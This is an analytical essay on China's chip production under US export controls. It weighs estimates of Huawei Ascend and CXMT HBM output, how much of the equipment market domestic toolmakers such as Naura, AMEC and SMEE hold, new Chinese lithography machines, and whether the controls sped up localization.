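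Besides facing low yields and missing tools, CXMT had little commercial reason to make HBM. Wang and colleagues report that its operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely from ordinary DRAM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM gives more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and CXMT earned a better margin on them. In the prospectus for its share offering, CXMT planned to spend 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion) on DRAM production and research, and did not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to raise CXMT's HBM capacity to about 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. If that happens, it will suggest that some of the delay in 2025 was a business decision.

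### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, almost twice its 2025 output:

| Processor | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

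The forecast that output would fall was roughly right for processors with HBM, which add up to 750,000, slightly fewer than in 2025. But it underestimated what Huawei could do without HBM. Half of the units are the 950PR, which Huawei appears to have designed around the shortage and which has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Patel and colleagues had mentioned slower memory as an option but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei aimed the 950PR at processing the user's prompt, the stage of running a model where bandwidth matters least.

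Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM is close to the earlier 250,000 partly by luck. Epoch AI counted the 950DT with 96 gigabytes of memory, while Patel and colleagues counted the 910C with 128. In total memory, Epoch AI's figure is about 28% lower, even though it also includes XMC, a smaller Chinese manufacturer.

The two estimates are also not fully independent. Epoch AI took CXMT's HBM wafer capacity from SemiAnalysis, so an error there would affect both. It then treated those capacities as year-end figures and allowed five months between starting a wafer and finishing a processor. Together, these assumptions cut the estimate for Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. They seem sensible, but with capacity growing sixfold in a year, the 2026 estimate depends heavily on when during the year that growth comes.

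### Why the verdict on controls changed

In September 2023, Patel and colleagues, including Xie, wrote that the export controls were clearly failing. Tsui (2023) reported in *Have US sanctions failed to hurt China's chip production?* that experts disagreed about this even then. Two years later, Patel and colleagues, again including Xie, judged that the controls had been effective in limiting Chinese chip production.

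The verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different products. The 2023 report was mainly about whether SMIC could make 7nm logic chips, which it could. The 2025 report says that SMIC had more than enough capacity for Huawei's processors, and it still calls the sanctions on SMIC and CXMT "flimsy". But the export controls on memory had changed. The 2023 report had noted that no equipment for HBM or advanced packaging was controlled. Suppliers could also still sell finished HBM to China, until the December 2024 rule stopped most legal sales.

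So the success that the authors describe in 2025 came mostly from a ban on a component. Controls on tools may have helped by slowing CXMT's own HBM, but CXMT could still buy many of the machines, and its poor yields and high profits on ordinary DRAM would have held HBM back anyway. Beijing's requests in trade talks also support this view. It asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but, according to the report, did not ask for lithography tools. This is only weak evidence that lithography was no longer a problem, because negotiators ask for what they think they can get.

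The authors probably overstate how much the HBM ban achieved. They calculate that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all of China's advanced logic capacity. At eight stacks each, that would take at least 40 million stacks, about three times China's stockpile. By June 2026, Wang and colleagues were describing tight supply at all three of the big HBM makers. Huawei would have had more memory without controls, but suppliers probably could not have sold it that much.

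### What a stockpile cannot supply

CXMT shows how much time a chipmaker can gain by stockpiling tools. Wang and colleagues expected it to add about 85,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2026, more than Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron would add. But CXMT was also buying new tools, so we can't tell from its growth how long the stockpile alone would last. It also needs buildings before it can install tools, and Wang and colleagues thought that construction times left it little room to expand faster.

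Skill is harder to stockpile than tools. CXMT's original technology came from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed Qimonda's patents and, according to CXMT's leaders, obtained 2.8 terabytes of its technical documents. Wang and colleagues give more weight to the people CXMT hired, including Karl-Heinz Kuesters, a former Qimonda vice-president who knew which laboratory designs would work in a factory. Engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron joined later, and Patel and colleagues say that Applied Materials, Lam and Tokyo Electron taught CXMT parts of the process. Even so, in early 2026 CXMT's cost per bit for DDR5, a current type of ordinary DRAM, was still more than 30% above the leaders'. Older process technology accounts for some of that difference, and stockpiling more tools would not remove the rest.

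Machines also wear out, and estimates of how long they would run without foreign support vary widely. Patel and colleagues thought in 2024 that if Washington blocked every tool and service with any American content, existing advanced fabs would be "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". Supporters of the MATCH Act say lithography machines could run for a few years. Six months seems too short for a company that has prepared, since it can stockpile spare parts along with the tools and take parts from machines it doesn't need. It might also find new parts abroad. According to the September 2025 report, Switzerland had no matching controls, so VAT Group, a Swiss supplier to Western toolmakers, could keep selling critical vacuum-chamber components to China.

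## Naura, AMEC and SMEE: how much Chinese tools can replace

How long China's stockpile of foreign tools has to last depends on what its own toolmakers can supply. Nearly all the evidence on the three best-known, Naura, AMEC and SMEE, comes from people other than Xie. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues, including Xie, wrote that "improved domestic options" would help Huawei equip its fabs.

The fullest account is Paul Triolo's American Affairs essay *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), which relies heavily on unnamed industry sources. Triolo opposes the export controls and refuses to use SemiAnalysis's data because, he says, the firm has a stake in showing that controls work. SemiAnalysis's writers want tighter controls, so any bias in the two accounts should run in opposite directions.

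### Naura

Naura has the widest range of the three. Besides etch and deposition tools, it sells furnaces, cleaning tools, ion implanters and machines that coat wafers with resist. Its best-documented production use in logic is at 28nm, where it supplies 60% of SMIC's oxidation and diffusion furnaces, according to *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell for the Washington think tank CSIS. TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) says the furnaces make up 60% of all the equipment on those lines, which can't be right, because a fab needs many other kinds of machine.

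Triolo calls Naura's tools a "cornerstone" of multipatterning at China's advanced fabs. That would mean the fabs use them at 7nm, but it's unclear from "cornerstone" whether they use them for a few steps or most of them.

In the first nine months of 2026, Naura's revenue rose 15% to 31.5 billion yuan (about $4.7 billion), according to 证券时报's *订单规模扩大 半导体设备商业绩频报喜* (2026). Its gross margin fell from 41.4% to 39.4%, which Naura blamed on discounts for large buyers and the cost of upgrading parts while customers tested its new products. Revenue grew 25% in the first half (Li, *China chip equipment maker Naura posts 25% revenue growth*, 2026) but only 1.3% in the third quarter. Naura said that orders were still increasing and that shortages of some materials were delaying deliveries.

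The ranking that put Naura fifth in the world for 2025 may overstate its position. China Daily (2026) cited brokers' forecasts of 46.8 to 52 billion yuan for Naura's 2025 revenue. The company had taken in about 27.3 billion by the end of September, so reaching even the low forecast required fourth-quarter revenue 75% higher than the third quarter's.

### AMEC

AMEC's etchers have their strongest track record in making memory chips. Triolo reports that YMTC and CXMT use them in high-volume production, and that AMEC had installed more than 5,000 etch chambers of its two main types by the end of 2024. Naura claims about 3,000.

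The evidence for logic is weaker. Accounts of Chinese progress often mention AMEC's 5nm etcher, but the Chinese press report that TrendForce relays says only that the machine had entered validation at TSMC, a stage when the customer is still testing a tool and may reject it. Triolo also mentions reports in 2025 that TSMC had stopped using Chinese tools in its 2nm fabs.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that AMEC's revenue and net profit both grew by more than 30% in 2025. Price competition was squeezing margins across the sector, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs import record volumes of US chipmaking equipment*. AMEC's chairman, Yin Zhiyao, wants to cover more than 60% of high-end equipment categories within five years, partly by buying other companies, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor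 equipment* (2026). Offering tools in a category is much easier than winning a large share of its market, and CSET's figures show that AMEC had about 5% of the world market for dry etch, its main business, in 2024.

### SMEE

SMEE is far behind the other two. The most advanced machine it sells is the SSA600 series, a scanner for 90nm chips that prints through air instead of water. In December 2025 it won a government contract worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for a scanner with 110nm resolution and an overlay of 15nm. An ASML immersion machine has an overlay of 2.5nm, according to Tom's Hardware. SMEE does not publish its revenue or margins.

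In 2023 SMEE announced a 28nm immersion scanner, the SSA/800. Tom's Hardware says that no fab has ever deployed it, but Triolo says that SMEE's first 28nm system went to SMIC in the summer of 2025, about three years late. Triolo may mean a machine that SMIC received for testing, or may be confusing SMEE's machine with one from another company, Yuliangsheng. By either account, SMEE's machine is not making chips for sale.

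### Why etchers come before scanners

A fab can try a Chinese etcher without risking much. It owns many etchers, so it can give the new one a single undemanding step and run it beside a foreign one. Tom's Hardware reported that SMIC's founder recently appeared on state television and urged Chinese fabs to start with batches of up to 100 wafers. If the trial goes badly, the fab loses those wafers and goes back to the foreign machine.

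A scanner is harder to build and test. Its laser, lenses and the moving stages that hold the mask and wafer must work together to within a few nanometres, so an excellent lens doesn't help if the stage drifts. The scanner must also align its patterns accurately with layers printed by other scanners, which in China are usually ASML's. Fabs also have few scanners to spare for experiments.

Difficulty varies within etch and deposition too. CSET found that in 2024 China had less than 1% of the world market for atomic layer deposition tools, which build films one layer of atoms at a time, but 35% of the market for tools that strip off used resist. Much of that 35% belongs to Mattson, an American company that Beijing E-Town bought in 2016. Patel and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that only Lam and Tokyo Electron could make the cryogenic etchers for the very deep holes in flash memory. A Chinese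 fab could therefore replace most of its etchers and still need a foreign one for an essential step.

### How much of the market Chinese tools have

Estimates of the localization rate for 2025 run from about 20% to 35%. The often-quoted 50% is a reported requirement for new capacity. Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026) and TrendForce's *Three Chinese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly Enter Global Top 20* (2026) give the lower estimates:

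| Figure | Who gives it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 35%, up from 25% in 2024 | China Semiconductor Industry Association | Chinese share of the tools "used" in China |
| 23.2%, up from 8% in 2021 | Yole Group | A "localization rate", undefined in the public summary |
| 20–30% | Analysts cited by Nikkei | Chinese share of equipment use |
| 50% | Unpublished government rule | Minimum Chinese share of the tools for new capacity |

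The association's 35% almost certainly describes one year's purchases, despite the word "used". If the stock of tools in Chinese fabs grew by a fifth in 2025, 85% of the new tools would have had to be Chinese to raise the Chinese share of the whole stock from 25% to 35%.

The association and Yole could both be right if one counted machines and the other spending. Chinese tools would then cost 56% as much as foreign ones on average, which is believable because Chinese firms mostly sell the simpler kinds. The two may also have counted different buyers. Including foreign-owned fabs in China would probably lower the rate.

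An older estimate is more clearly defined. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen found that Chinese firms supplied 9.6%, by value, of the equipment that customers in China bought in 2023. Bernstein, an equity research firm, put the share at 15%. A rise from either figure to 23% by value in 2025 is easier to believe than a rise to 35%.

Estimates for particular tools differ even more. TrendForce gives Chinese shares of more than 40% for etch and deposition, 25% for measurement and 18% for lithography. The Chinese data provider Ijiwei puts deposition at 20% to 30% and lithography below 5%. Packaging machines probably explain much of the lithography gap. AMIES, an SMEE spinoff, had delivered 500 lithography machines by August 2025, and Triolo describes its business as packaging and other back-end work. Such machines print much coarser patterns than a fab's scanners,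 so the 18% figure is a poor guide to whether China can replace ASML.

A chipmaker's approval to expand depends on the 50% rule. Triolo thinks officials probably never wrote it down, that they apply it mainly to memory and older logic, and that they make exceptions where no suitable Chinese tool exists. YMTC's third fab has reportedly passed the threshold. The rule guarantees Chinese toolmakers a market, but a fab could probably meet it while importing every scanner.

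### The new immersion machines

The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported Aishengna's immersion scanners on 27 July 2026. "Mass production" overstates the plan, which was for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines* (2026). ASML delivers roughly 130 immersion machines a year, so those targets are about 4% and 15% of its output.

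Aishengna is a state-owned company founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital. It took in engineers from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, a start-up half-owned by SiCarrier. SMIC has been testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner since September 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times compared that machine with an ASML model from 2008 and reported that SMIC aimed to bring it into production from 2027.

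Aishengna's own first machines were due to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, also for validation. The machines reportedly print 28nm features in one exposure and could reach 7nm with multipatterning. When those reports came out, nobody had shown a machine in public or disclosed its speed or overlay.

Many of the critical parts still come from Japan, and late deliveries of parts held the 2026 target to five. Tom's Hardware doesn't say which parts. The 28nm scanner at SMIC reportedly has a Chinese laser and wafer stage, but American Affairs cautions that nobody outside can verify how much of it is Chinese.

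ASML's worldwide output is a harsh comparison, because China only has to supply its own fabs. Twenty Chinese machines running nonstop would print almost 20,000 wafers a month at half the speed assumed earlier for SMIC's scanners and the same 60 passes per wafer. That would add significantly to China's capacity, but only if the machines' overlay is good enough for multipatterning, and overlay is where a new scanner is most likely to fall short.

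Chinese companies and local governments also have an incentive to exaggerate their progress because they compete for Beijing's money and attention, as Jacob Wentz and Anita Lin argue in CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*. Their example is an electron-beam machine that Hangzhou's government promoted as a milestone. It draws patterns point by point, which makes it far too slow for mass production.

### The EUV prototype

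China's EUV prototype is much further from use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers had completed it in a Shenzhen laboratory early that year and that it generated EUV light. By the summer of 2026 it had not exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. Beijing wants working chips from it by 2028, but Reuters's sources thought 2030 more realistic.

Chinese EUV light sources are still too weak. One group has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines. Another converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5%. A working machine would also need extremely precise mirrors, and a fab would need new resists and nearly flawless masks. American Affairs points out that no Chinese company is known to make a production-proven equivalent of the leading mask-writing machines. Triolo has heard that SiCarrier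 has had a prototype for a year and is already fitting other tools around it, but treats this more optimistic account as unverified.

### Did the controls speed this up?

Critics of export controls say the controls created a market for Chinese tools. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell of CSIS write that before the controls, Chinese toolmakers had only 10% to 15% of their home market despite years of state support, because fabs preferred better foreign machines. Once fabs feared losing those machines, they began buying Chinese ones. Triolo adds that YMTC lost American tools and servicing in 2022 and turned to AMEC and Naura, which gained production experience they would otherwise have struggled to get. An industry insider he spoke to called this the "largest unforced technology transfer in history".

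Patel and colleagues, including Xie, had already rejected the general argument in September 2025, writing that China's drive for self-sufficiency "predates US export controls". They were arguing against selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China and gave no market data on tools.

Allen's CSIS paper has better evidence for the same point. In a 2015 roadmap, the Chinese government called for domestic firms to supply half the equipment for 90nm to 32nm chips by 2020, and for China to make its own immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. But Allen also reports that YMTC assigned more than 800 people to remove American technology from its supply chain in 2019, when no significant controls applied to it. Allen attributes this to fear of future controls, so it also supports the critics. China wanted its own tools before 2018, but American restrictions on other Chinese companies made the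 fabs take the goal more seriously.

Patel and colleagues made a narrower prediction in the October 2024 report, which Xie did not co-write. They expected AMEC to take market share in etching copper and insulating films regardless of Western restrictions, because subsidies and pressure to buy Chinese tools would decide who won the orders.

The timing of the gains supports the critics' case. Yole's localization rate nearly tripled between 2021 and 2025. CSET found that China's share of world sales of polishing tools rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023. Piotech gained nearly all its share of the chemical vapour deposition market in the two years to 2024.

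However, shares of the world market overstate the change. China bought a record $49.5 billion of equipment in 2024, so Chinese toolmakers would have gained world share even if their share at home had stayed the same. According to Allen's figures, Chinese toolmakers' research spending also grew very quickly before 2022 and somewhat more slowly afterwards.

If Allen's 9.6% for 2023 is comparable with Yole's 8% for 2021, the domestic share hardly moved in the first year of the controls and then rose quickly. Stockpiling could explain the delay, because rush orders for foreign tools left less money for Chinese ones. The controls may therefore have slowed localization before they sped it up.

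Comparing types of tool gives a different result. Chinese tools have replaced foreign ones least in lithography, which faces some of the tightest controls, while Chinese firms have more than 80% of the market for resist-stripping tools at mature nodes. Which tools China can make evidently depends more on technical difficulty than on controls, though controls could still affect how soon fabs buy the tools it can make.

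The best test would compare YMTC with CXMT, which according to Triolo did not lose American tools until January 2025. Piotech's share of one type of deposition tool at YMTC has doubled from 15% to 30%, as the critics would predict. Without the equivalent figure for CXMT, it is hard to know how much of that rise would have happened anyway.

The controls probably brought forward purchases of Chinese etch and deposition tools, especially at fabs that lost their American suppliers. But Patel and colleagues are probably right that AMEC would have won much of the easier etch business anyway. Triolo's conclusion that Washington can slow Chinese toolmakers only by relaxing the controls now seems doubtful, because even if it relaxed them, the 50% rule would still reserve much of the market for those toolmakers.

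### Controls on components

In 2024 Patel and colleagues proposed restricting fewer than 100 critical components that China's toolmakers need, including EUV optics, precision mask stages and the radio-frequency generators that power plasma etchers. They argued that US controls were the wrong way round, with strict limits on AI chips, looser ones on the tools that make them and none on the tools' components. They said this gave China both a reason to build tools and the means to do it. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues, this time with Xie, welcomed the Trump administration's plan to control such subsystems.

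"None" was an overstatement for American parts. Allen says Chinese toolmakers could no longer legally buy American subcomponents after the 2022 rules. The larger gap was in allied countries, and Patel and colleagues give the example of optics from the German company Zeiss.

The case for component controls is strongest in lithography. If late deliveries of parts can limit Aishengna to five machines, a Japanese export ban could probably stop production until China found replacements. The ban would need the Japanese government's agreement, and it would work best before Chinese suppliers learn to make the parts.

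The benefit is less certain for etch and deposition. Naura's delivery delays show that it too can run short of materials, but it has not said which ones were scarce or whether they were foreign. It held 33.9 billion yuan of inventory at the end of September 2026, more than its revenue for the previous nine months, according to 凤凰网's *北方华创涨停* (2026). Naura could keep building machines for some time after a ban if much of that inventory is imported parts, but a ban would hurt much sooner if most of it is finished machines awaiting delivery or customers' approval.
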